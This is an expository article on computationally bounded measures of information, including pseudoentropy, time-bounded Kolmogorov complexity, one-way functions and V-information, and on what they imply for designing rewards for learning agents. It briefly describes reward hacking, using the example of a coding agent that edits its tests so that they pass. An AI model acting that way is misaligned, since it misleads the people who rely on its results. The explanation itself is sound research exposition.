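# Computationally bounded notions of information and what they imply for reward design

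## What changes when the observer has limited computing power?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Its measures describe an observer who can carry out any calculation, however long. Real observers, whether people, programs or neural networks, can carry out only a limited number of steps, so a signal that in principle determines the answer to a question can be useless to an observer who can't complete the calculation needed to work it out.

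Newer definitions of information, mostly from cryptography and machine learning, start from a *bounded observer*, which is a predictor, learner or judge limited to a stated amount of computation or a stated class of models. These definitions are relevant to the design of rewards, the scores from which many AI systems learn, because a reward is a signal and the system that receives it has limited computing power. Few papers connect these definitions to reward design directly, so much of the connection is inference from theorems about ciphers and measurements on trained models.

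*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that how fast something can be computed, and not only whether it can be computed, matters for philosophical topics from mathematical knowledge to economic rationality. One of these topics is the problem of logical omniscience. Standard theories of knowledge assume that a person knows every logical consequence of what she knows. On these theories, anyone who has learned the rules of chess already knows whether White can force a win. Shannon's information theory makes the same assumption about its observer.

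### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

The *Shannon entropy* of a random quantity is the average surprise of its outcomes. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and averaging over the outcomes gives

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.32, so its entropy, the average over many tosses, is 0.47 bits. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits per toss needed to report a long run of tosses.

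The *mutual information* between X and Y is how much knowing X reduces the entropy of Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin toss and texts you the result. If the friend never errs, the text carries 1 bit of information about the toss. If the friend misreads one toss in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text carries 0.53 bits. If the friend guesses without looking, the text carries 0 bits.

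Both measures describe random sources, not single strings. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce 0101010101 and 1001011100 with the same probability, 1 in 1,024, though the first has an obvious pattern. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, distinguishes them by the length of the shortest program that outputs each string, however long the program runs. "Print 01 five times" produces the first string, but for the second a program can do little better than list the digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show the sense in which one string is objectively more random than another.

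With ten digits the example is only suggestive, because changing the programming language can change K by up to a constant, which can easily exceed ten bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* warns that K reveals little about small datasets for this reason. With a million digits the contrast is solid, because the alternating string still needs only a one-line program, while fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

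K has two drawbacks for anyone with a real computer. No program can compute it in general, since that would mean running every shorter program, and some of those never stop. K also does not depend on running time. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program can print them, so their K is low. It would be just as low if that program needed longer than the age of the universe to print them.

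The *data processing inequality* also relies on unlimited computing power. Under this theorem, no computation on a signal X can add information about its source Y: for any function t, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). If the friend's text is translated, compressed or fed to a neural network, the result still carries at most 0.53 bits about the coin. Anyone who has X can compute t(X) without further information, so t(X) cannot contain anything that X lacks. Similarly, running a program f on a string raises its complexity K by at most about the length of f.

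Finzi and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with experience in the case of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games using only their rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by either classical measure the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level. They therefore propose *epiplexity* as a measure of the structure an observer can learn. It is the length of the time-limited model that gives the shortest total description of the data.

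### Polynomial time and negligible chances

Computer scientists judge what a bounded observer can compute by how quickly the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, and takes twice as long with every added bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two tasks. Euclid's algorithm can check whether two numbers share a factor with at most five divisions per decimal digit, or 2,000 for 400-digit numbers. Factoring a single 400-digit number by trying every smaller number takes roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions, or 10²⁰⁰ if the search stops at the square root. Better factoring methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

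A probability is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, so that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰, and every other such fraction. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition fits polynomial time because if each try has a negligible chance of success, the chance that any of a polynomial number of tries succeeds is also negligible. When n = 256, n³ is about 17 million, and the chance of at least one success in that many tries, each with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, is roughly 10⁻⁷⁰.

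These conventions are about growth, so they can mislead in particular cases. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but already infeasible at n = 40, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ simple steps finishes in minutes on an ordinary computer at that size. Finzi and colleagues also expect finer distinctions, such as between quadratic time and higher powers, to matter for neural networks even where cryptographers can ignore them.

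### An encrypted plan

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted orders. In Shannon's sense, the intercepted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. Suppose the orders have an entropy of one million bits and the cipher uses a 256-bit secret key. Anyone with both the ciphertext and the key could read the orders, so the ciphertext alone leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about them. It must therefore carry at least 999,744 of the million bits. Real orders are also redundant, like all language, so nearly every wrong key produces gibberish and the last 256 bits of uncertainty disappear too.

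Diffie and Hellman (1976) observed in *New Directions in Cryptography* that an ordinary ciphertext determines both the message and the key, so its security "resides solely in the cost of computing them". The exception in common use was the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length. Every message of that length then remains possible, and the mutual information between message and ciphertext is zero. Public-key encryption, which the paper also proposed, lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt. It can never be as secure as the one-time pad, because the published material always determines the secret and a long enough search would find it.

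Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, aimed for a scheme in which an eavesdropper without the key cannot obtain any information about the message from the ciphertext. Public-key encryption cannot achieve this in Shannon's sense of information. Their fuller paper, *Probabilistic Encryption*, states the requirement exactly: whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext, she can also efficiently compute without it. Their scheme has to make random choices while encrypting, because under a fixed public rule an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is either "attack" or "wait" could encrypt both words and compare the results with the ciphertext.

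For a bounded observer, computation can create information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. Plaintext and ciphertext have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, but a language-processing program can use the plaintext and gets almost nothing from the ciphertext. Xu and colleagues propose a measure called *V-information*, which is how much a signal reduces the prediction loss of predictors from a fixed class V. Decrypting the message increases its V-information but, by the data processing inequality, cannot increase its mutual information.

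All of this rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Goldwasser and Micali assume that a particular problem in number theory is hard. Diffie and Hellman had already noted that the complexity theory of their day dealt with the hardest instances of a problem, whereas a cipher needs typical instances to be hard. If someone found a fast attack, an eavesdropper could read the plan in an intercepted ciphertext that had previously looked like noise, but the ciphertext's entropy and its mutual information with the plan would not change.

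### Rewards for a learner with a budget

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an *agent*, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a *policy*, which may involve chance. One complete attempt is an *episode*, and the agent receives a *reward* during the episode or at its end. The reward is only a number, with no explanation or model answer. For a language model in training, an episode might be one written solution to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

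*Policy-gradient* methods use such numbers to change behaviour. After an episode, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions just taken more probable, in proportion to the reward. Each episode contributes the term R · ∇ log π, where R is the reward, π is the probability the policy gave to the actions taken, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. Averaged over many episodes, these terms point in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. An episode with R = 0 contributes nothing. Most practical versions first subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward of a batch of attempts, so that only differences between attempts count and the policy does not change if every attempt in the batch earns the same reward.

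Sometimes a program can check the result and produce the score used in training. Where only people can judge, developers usually collect human ratings or comparisons and train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the human verdict, to score the attempts that people don't have time to read. In both cases the score is a *proxy reward*, and the outcome the designer wants is the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls or fails to rise. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing all tests can edit the tests instead of writing a working program.

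If the agent is a bounded observer, a designer has to ask three questions about any reward: when the agent can learn good behaviour from it within a feasible number of episodes and computation steps, when the agent can exploit it, and when the agent learns nothing from it even though the signals it receives determine the right answer in Shannon's sense. The best computing budget may depend on the reward. Extra computation may make a useless reward learnable, but with a different reward it may let the agent exploit a flaw in the proxy.

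### The lock

In a toy example, a lock has a key of n bits, each set by a fair coin flip, so the key's entropy is n bits. In each episode, the agent submits one n-bit string and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise.

With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and an agent making a million attempts per second would exhaust them in under thirteen days. With n = 256 there are about 10⁷⁷. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 250-digit binary number already exceeds the age of the universe measured in Planck times, which are extremely short units of time derived from fundamental physical constants. An agent that had made one attempt per Planck time since the Big Bang would have tried only a tiny fraction of the keys.

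In the simplest variant, the agent gets no hint and sees only its rewards. In another, the lock displays a copy of the key encrypted with a randomised public-key cipher, and the designer keeps the decryption key. The display completely determines the key, which it would not do under a one-time pad. Diffie and Hellman compared a secret like the decryption key to a lock's combination. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock in seconds, a skilled locksmith without it needs hours, and a designer who forgets it has no advantage over the locksmith.

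A third variant changes the reward to give one point for every bit of the guess that matches the key. If the key is 1011, the guess 1001 gets 3 points instead of the 0 it would get under the original reward. This score is a proxy, because the designer wants the door to open, and a guess that gets 3 of the 4 points leaves it shut.

The last variant keeps the all-or-nothing reward and adds hints called *noisy parities*. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. For each hint, the lock selects a random subset of positions and displays them with the parity of the key's bits there. Each displayed parity has a one in ten chance of being wrong. With the key 1011 and the positions 1, 3 and 4, the true parity is 1. Each hint is like the text from the friend who misreads one toss in ten, and it carries at most the same 0.53 bits, here about the key as a whole.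 By Shannon's count, identifying a 40-bit key takes at least 76 hints and a 256-bit key at least 483, and an observer with unlimited time would need only somewhat more.

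## When does a computable string look random?

*Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, written K^t, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within t steps, where t grows with the string's length n, for example as n³. The random-looking digits of π still have a low K^t, because a short program can print them quickly. K^t limits how long the program may run, but not how long an observer may spend looking for it. Cryptographers instead limit the observer, and under their definitions the output of a short, fast program can look random.

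### A price for running time

K^t is at most n + c for some constant c because, as Liu and Pass (2020) note in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, every string has a program that contains it and is only c bits longer. Unlike K, K^t is computable. We can run every program of up to n + c bits for t steps and keep the shortest one that prints the string. This takes about 2ⁿ⁺ᶜ · t steps, which is infeasible for all but the shortest strings.

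The limit is also abrupt, since a program that needs one step too many doesn't count at all. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities*, defined a measure called Kt that gives running time a price instead:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that output x.

Doubling a program's running time raises its score by one, the same as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps scores 140, which is worse than the 130 scored by a 120-bit program that finishes in 2¹⁰ steps.

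The logarithm comes from *universal search*, Levin's general method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs every possible program, giving each one of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the time. It can do this in rounds. In round k, it runs each program of length l ≤ k for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps and checks any output. If no program is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most one, so round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps. A program that needs T steps to find and check a solution succeeds once 2ᵏ⁻ˡ reaches T, which happens when k reaches l + log₂T. The search therefore takes roughly 2 to the power l + log₂T steps, and the exponent is that program's score in Kt.

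Universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other algorithm for such a problem, but the constant can be enormous. If the best method has a 100-bit program, the search can take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* calls the search inapplicable in this form because of these constants. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) agrees that each wasted bit in the programming language doubles the time, but doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still prove hard theorems, which suggests to him that they contain an efficient general method of guessing, though he leaves the question open.

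Universal search has no advantage over trying the keys in order when the lock has a random 256-bit key, because almost no such key can be produced by a program much shorter than the key.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. More exactly, f can be computed in polynomial time, but given f(x) for a random n-bit input x, every polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). A function that deletes the first half of its input is not one-way, even though its output contains no information about that half, because replacing the missing half with any bits gives an input with the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function.

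Two random sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test accepts samples from both with probabilities that differ by a negligible amount. A test is any polynomial-time program that answers yes or no. For example, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are easy to distinguish from 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A test that accepts strings with more than 550 heads accepts the biased coin's strings more than 99% of the time and the fair coin's less than 1% of the time.

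A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast, deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Blum and Micali and, separately, Yao developed the idea in the early 1980s. The output needs to be only one bit longer than the seed. In *Computational Entropy*, Vadhan (2019) describes how applying such a generator repeatedly can produce output of any polynomial length without a longer seed.

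Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. For a function with n-bit inputs, their construction needs a seed of around n¹⁰ bits, which is 10²⁰ bits for n = 100, before constant factors. Vadhan presents a later construction that needs about n³ bits, or a million for the same n. A pseudorandom generator also gives a one-way function, because anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random strings. One-way functions therefore exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do.

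Yao also proved that passing every efficient test is equivalent to *next-bit unpredictability*, which means that no efficient predictor, given any initial stretch of the output, can guess the next bit with probability noticeably above one half. A good predictor makes a good test. Conversely, suppose a test accepts a generator's 1,000-bit outputs 10 percentage points more often than it accepts coin tosses. If we replace the generator's bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, the difference disappears after 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must have lowered the acceptance rate by 0.01 points or more. At that position, the test accepts more often with the true bit than with a coin toss, and a predictor can use this difference to guess the bit correctly at least 50.01% of the time.

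Therefore, if a language model or any other system that learns by predicting the next symbol trains and runs in polynomial time, its average loss on a secure generator's output stays at essentially one bit per bit, whatever its architecture.

These definitions apply to sources, not single strings. For any string, there is a trivial test that accepts only that string. Such tests don't work against a generator because its seed is random, so nobody can know in advance which outputs the test should accept.

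### Two kinds of pseudoentropy

Many sources are partly random and partly predictable. Consider a string of 500 zeros followed by 500 bits from a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. Its Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, yet it appears to have 500 bits under every efficient test. Håstad and his co-authors introduced *pseudoentropy* to define this apparent entropy precisely. A source X has pseudoentropy of at least k bits if there is a source Y, with Shannon entropy of at least k bits, that no efficient test can distinguish from X.

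In *Computational analogues of entropy*, Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson studied versions based on *min-entropy*, the surprise of the most likely outcome. This measure of worst-case uncertainty can be much lower than Shannon entropy, which measures the average. Karanko, in *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy*, gives the example of a source that outputs all zeros half the time, and otherwise a one followed by random bits. At 1,000 bits, this source has a Shannon entropy of about 500 bits but a min-entropy of 1 bit. Its output would make a very weak password, since an attacker who guesses all zeros is right half the time.

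The computational version of min-entropy has two more parameters, a circuit size s and an advantage ε. A source X has *HILL entropy* of at least k, named after the initials of Håstad and his co-authors, if there is some Y with min-entropy k such that no circuit of size s distinguishes X from Y with an advantage greater than ε. Reyzin (2011), in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*, also describes *Yao entropy*, which is based on compression. A source has Yao entropy of at least k if, for every efficient pair of a compressor and a decompressor, the chance of recovering a string from an ℓ-bit code is at most 2^(ℓ−k) + ε. A source with k bits of true min-entropy meets this bound because there are only 2^ℓ codes, so the decompressor can produce at most 2^ℓ different strings, each with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. If k is 1,000, compression to 990 bits works with a probability of at most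 1 in 1,024.

High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy, because compressing a string, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original is an efficient test. If this test succeeded more often on a source X than it could on any source with k bits of min-entropy, it would distinguish X from all such sources. The converse can fail when the observer also has some related information. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007) proved in *Conditional Computational Entropy* that a source can then resist every efficient compressor and still be recognisable as non-random.

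A string can be hard to guess without looking random. Suppose the lock displayed f(key), where f is a one-way function that never gives two keys the same output. The agent could not feasibly guess the key, but it could recognise it at once by applying f and comparing the result with the display. Vadhan uses this kind of case to show that an unguessable string can have almost no pseudoentropy for an observer who has seen the output of f on that string. This matters for reward design because many rewards score answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

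Pseudoentropy can only be a lower bound. Vadhan points out that an analogous definition of "at most k bits" would be useless, because every source is indistinguishable from one with very little entropy. A random sample of slightly more than polynomially many strings from the source is enough to fool every efficient test, and the entropy of a random pick from that sample is only the logarithm of the sample's size.

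### One generator, different verdicts

In this example, a generator assumed to be secure stretches 128 random bits to 1,000. Its program has length c and runs for 2¹⁵ steps, which is within the limit t.

| Measure | 1,000 fair coin tosses | The generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000 bits | at most 128 bits |
| K^t of a typical string | about 1,000 bits | at most 128 + c bits |
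| Kt of a typical string | about 1,010 | at most 143 + c |
| Pseudoentropy | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits |

The Shannon entropy is low because applying a fixed function to the seed cannot add any. K^t is low because the seed and the generator's program together form a short, fast description of the output. The pseudoentropy is high because no efficient test can tell the output from 1,000 coin tosses. A file-compression program could not shorten the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output also counts as noise under their measure, with almost no learnable structure.

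An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds. The generator has at most that many outputs, so a string of 1,000 coin tosses matches one of them with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷², and this observer would almost never be wrong. At a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about eleven trillion years.

The constant c can invalidate the comparison when the string is only 1,000 bits long. The program for a real cipher could easily be several thousand bits long, in which case a program that prints the string directly would be shorter. One remedy is to choose a programming language with the generator built in, which makes c small. Another is to stretch the same seed to a million bits, which makes c small relative to the output.

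### What a fast estimator of K^t could do

The table suggests a way to attack generators. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, and each prints at most one string. So among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ has a K^t below 900. If c is 100, every output of the generator has a K^t of at most 228. Someone with a fast program for K^t could therefore flag any string whose K^t is below 900 as generated. This test would flag every output of the generator and almost no strings of coin tosses.

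With the threshold at 564, even an estimator that was wrong by 300 bits in either direction would separate the two groups. The same argument applies to every generator that runs within the time limit and stretches its seed enough. So if pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can estimate K^t well on every string. Liu and Pass credit this observation to Kabanets and Cai and to Allender and colleagues.

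The argument fails if the estimator may sometimes be wrong. The generator's outputs make up at most a 2⁻⁸⁷² fraction of all 1,000-bit strings, so an estimator could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about nearly all strings. For example, a trivial estimator that always outputs the string's length is almost always nearly correct on random strings.

Liu and Pass closed this gap with generators that stretch their seeds very little. Suppose a generator turns 1,000 bits into 1,030 and never gives two seeds the same output. Its outputs then make up about one in a billion of all 1,030-bit strings. An estimator that is wrong on only one string in ten billion can be wrong on at most about 11% of these outputs, so it still correctly estimates that most of them have descriptions about 30 bits shorter than a typical string's. In general, the stretch is a multiple of log n, and the output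 loses only a similar multiple of log n bits of the seed's entropy. The outputs then make up a polynomially small fraction of all strings rather than an exponentially small one. Liu and Pass could not build such a generator outright from every one-way function, but they built one that works for a large enough share of seeds for the proof.

They also proved the converse, that if K^t is hard to compute, a one-way function exists. Their function f takes a number ℓ and a block of random bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert f could find the K^t of a string z by looking for a 1-bit program that prints z, then a 2-bit program, and so on. The first length at which the inversion succeeds is K^t(z).

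An inverter that rarely fails on outputs of f also rarely fails on random strings, even though f does not produce all strings equally often. This is because every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, so f produces each one, labelled with the length of its shortest program, with at least 1/n of the probability that coin tosses would, up to a constant factor.

Together these arguments show that, for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1+δ)n with any fixed δ > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average*. This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings for all large enough n. The equivalence also holds for estimates that may be off by a multiple of log n. Any efficient algorithm that did slightly better than the trivial estimator would break every one-way function, every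 pseudorandom generator, and all ordinary secret-key encryption with keys shorter than the message.

Levin recalls that Kolmogorov suggested decades earlier that the search for short, fast programs might be a good test case for whether search problems are exponentially hard. For a bounded observer, the theorem connects two seemingly separate questions: whether anyone can efficiently recognise that a string has a short description, and whether anyone can keep a secret with a short key.

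One-way functions also make information depend on the order in which two strings are described. Under Kolmogorov complexity, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. If y = f(x) for a one-way f that never gives two inputs the same output, then y needs almost no further description once x is known. But the description of x given y must be too long to find quickly by trial and error.

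### A single sequence with no seed

Generators get their unpredictability from a random seed, but many facts that a reasoner cannot yet work out involve no randomness. For any n, for example, it is already fixed whether the 10ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a 7, and a long enough calculation would find the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it has time to prove or refute them.

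Their reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which traders can buy or sell a share in it. A share pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if false. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose one in ten statements in a sequence is true, and no permitted rule for choosing among them can select statements with a different long-run frequency of truth. If the reasoner kept pricing these statements at 5%, a trader could buy a share in each, paying 0.05 and receiving 0.10 on average, so the profits would grow without limit. If the price were too low only on certain days, the trader could buy on those days, and one in ten of the chosen statements would still be true. The reasoner's probabilities must therefore converge to 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this, and also cover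 sequences whose frequency varies in a way the reasoner can compute, such as 10% for odd-numbered statements and 50% for even-numbered ones.

The permitted rules may use the reasoner's own past prices, but they must be patient, meaning they wait for earlier statements to be settled before betting heavily on new ones. Otherwise a trader could build up large debts before any bet paid out. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so there is no date by which the prices must be close to 10%. When a proof or calculation settles a statement, its probability moves to 0 or 1.

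A computable sequence can look random to a bounded reasoner without looking like fair coin flips. The reasoner learns how often each symbol appears, and the remaining variation is noise to it. It is only a conjecture that the digits of π behave this way for every efficient rule.

### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. If P and NP were equal, a fast algorithm could find a matching input for any output of any function that is easy to compute. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because these functions must be hard to invert on typical instances, not just on some.

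The claim that any particular generator has high pseudoentropy depends on this assumption, but the counting argument, the construction of generators from one-way functions, and Liu and Pass's equivalence do not. Liu and Pass's function f is unusual because, by their theorem, it is at least weakly one-way if any one-way function exists. However, f is not a practical cipher, and the ciphers in daily use depend on more specific assumptions that could fail even if one-way functions exist.

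Some of these specific assumptions have failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

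On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms, but they see no immediate threat to the public and regard the newer US post-quantum standards as unaffected. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in another. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin,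 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the companies did not intend to publish their methods and planned to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

Without the details, outsiders cannot judge how large the weaknesses are. An attack may only reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. That is a serious flaw in a cipher, but 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far beyond any existing computer. Breaking some ciphers also does not refute the existence of one-way functions. By Liu and Pass's theorem, refuting it would require an efficient algorithm that computes K^t correctly on nearly all strings, at least for infinitely many lengths.

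Even so, the announcement shows that "looks random" has two senses. Pseudoentropy depends on every efficient test, including undiscovered ones. If a newly discovered attack provides an efficient test, the source never had the pseudoentropy that cryptographers attributed to it. How random a source looks to actual observers depends on the tests they know, which can change suddenly. Similarly, a designer who expects the lock's encrypted display of its key to be noise to the agent is relying on the agent having only the attacks known today. An agent that discovers a new one could read the key.

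## How much of a signal can a given predictor use?

V-information, unlike pseudoentropy, depends only on a set of predictors that the user chooses, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design. Researchers can therefore estimate it from data, and the same signal can carry different amounts of information for different observers.

### The definition

Xu and colleagues call the chosen set V a *predictive family*. Each member f receives either a signal x or a blank input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of a quantity Y. If the true value is y, the loss is log₂(1/f[x](y)) bits, which is the surprise of y under that forecast. The *conditional V-entropy* H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that members of V can reach with the signal, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. V-information is the difference:

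I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*: for any forecast that some member can make, V must contain a member that makes this forecast whatever the input. Without this condition, V-information could be negative. Suppose a friend guesses the result of a coin toss without looking and texts you the guess, and the only predictor that uses the text always gives 90% probability to the reported side. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the guess is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, or 1.74 bits on average. Without the text, the average loss is 1 bit, so the V-information would be −0.74 bits. Under optional ignorance, V also contains a predictor that makes the best no-text forecast whatever the text, so V-information is never negative. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

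If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the variance that a linear regression explains. Adding members to V never raises either entropy, but the difference between them, which is the V-information, can rise or fall. For example, if no member of V can output the correct base rate of Y, adding one that does makes the signal look less useful.

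Unlike mutual information, V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. If h is a one-way function, fast predictors can use x to predict h(x) but can hardly use h(x) to predict x. V-information can also distinguish signals that have the same mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues generated 20-frame videos of handwritten digits moving by deterministic rules, so that every pair of frames had the same mutual information. For a neural network that predicts images, nearby frames contained more usable information about each other than distant ones. An algorithm could use this difference to recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

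### The lock with an encrypted key

Let X be the lock's encrypted display and Y the key, which is either 40 or 256 bits long. The mutual information between X and Y equals the key's length. Without the display, the best forecast gives every key the same probability, and its log loss also equals the key's length. If the cipher is secure, no fast predictor does noticeably better with the display, so the V-information is almost zero. Decrypting the display makes all the key's bits usable.

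This result requires each lock to have its own decryption key. If all locks shared one, the family of fast programs would include one with that decryption key built in, and the V-information would be the full 40 or 256 bits. Someone without the decryption key still couldn't find this program. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that V-information has this limitation in general, because it depends on how well the best member of V predicts, not on how many examples a learner needs to find it.

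An agent can still find a 40-bit key by brute force, but only by trying keys in the lock itself, because the randomised cipher gives it no way to check a guess against the display. If the display used a fixed public rule instead, a predictor could check each guess by encrypting it. The table gives the V-information of this second kind of display for predictors that have no better attack than brute force. Its times assume a million trials per second.

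| Trial encryptions allowed | 40-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (about a second) | 0.00004 bits | under 10⁻⁶⁸ bits |
| 2⁴⁰ (about thirteen days) | 40 bits | under 10⁻⁶² bits |
| No limit | 40 bits | 256 bits |

With 2²⁰ trials, a predictor finds the 40-bit key about one time in a million. It gains about 40 bits when it succeeds, so its average gain is 0.00004 bits.

### Estimating V-information and choosing V

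To estimate V-information, one finds the members of V that best predict Y in a dataset, with and without the signal, and subtracts one average loss from the other. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If the natural logarithm of every probability that V assigns lies between −B and B, then with N examples the estimate is within

4·R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. R_N is the *Rademacher complexity* of V, which measures how well its members can fit random noise in N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for richer families.

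For example, suppose V never assigns a probability below 0.7%, so that B is 5. With a million examples and 98% confidence, the second term alone is 0.044 bits. Many published differences in V-information are smaller, so the theorem does not guarantee that they are real. Training a large neural network also may not find the best member of its family.

Mutual information is even harder to estimate. One standard method compares N samples at a time, and its estimate cannot exceed log₂N bits, so it would need batches of about a trillion samples to measure the 40 bits in the lock's display. Another method's estimate has a variance of at least (2ᴵ − 1)/N when the true value is I bits, so it would also need about a trillion samples.

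V-information is easier to estimate because it assumes a particular family of predictors, V, but that family may be too simple to capture real relationships or so rich that it overfits. A result for one family also may not hold for another. For example, Xu and colleagues trained representations of people's records to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from one kind of predictor. A small neural network of a different kind could still predict the attribute, scoring 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

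### Single examples and single features

V-information is an average over many examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced *pointwise V-information*, or PVI, to score them one at a time:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the best predictor with the signal and g is the best without it. Suppose three labels are equally common. If the signal raises the probability of the correct label from 1/3 to 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.02, the PVI is −4.06 bits.

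A strongly negative PVI can reveal a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the language model BERT on sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. "Cynthia chewed", marked ungrammatical, had a PVI of −3.5 bits. They think this label and some others among the ten examples with the lowest PVI are mistakes. In all three datasets they examined, predictions began to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits.

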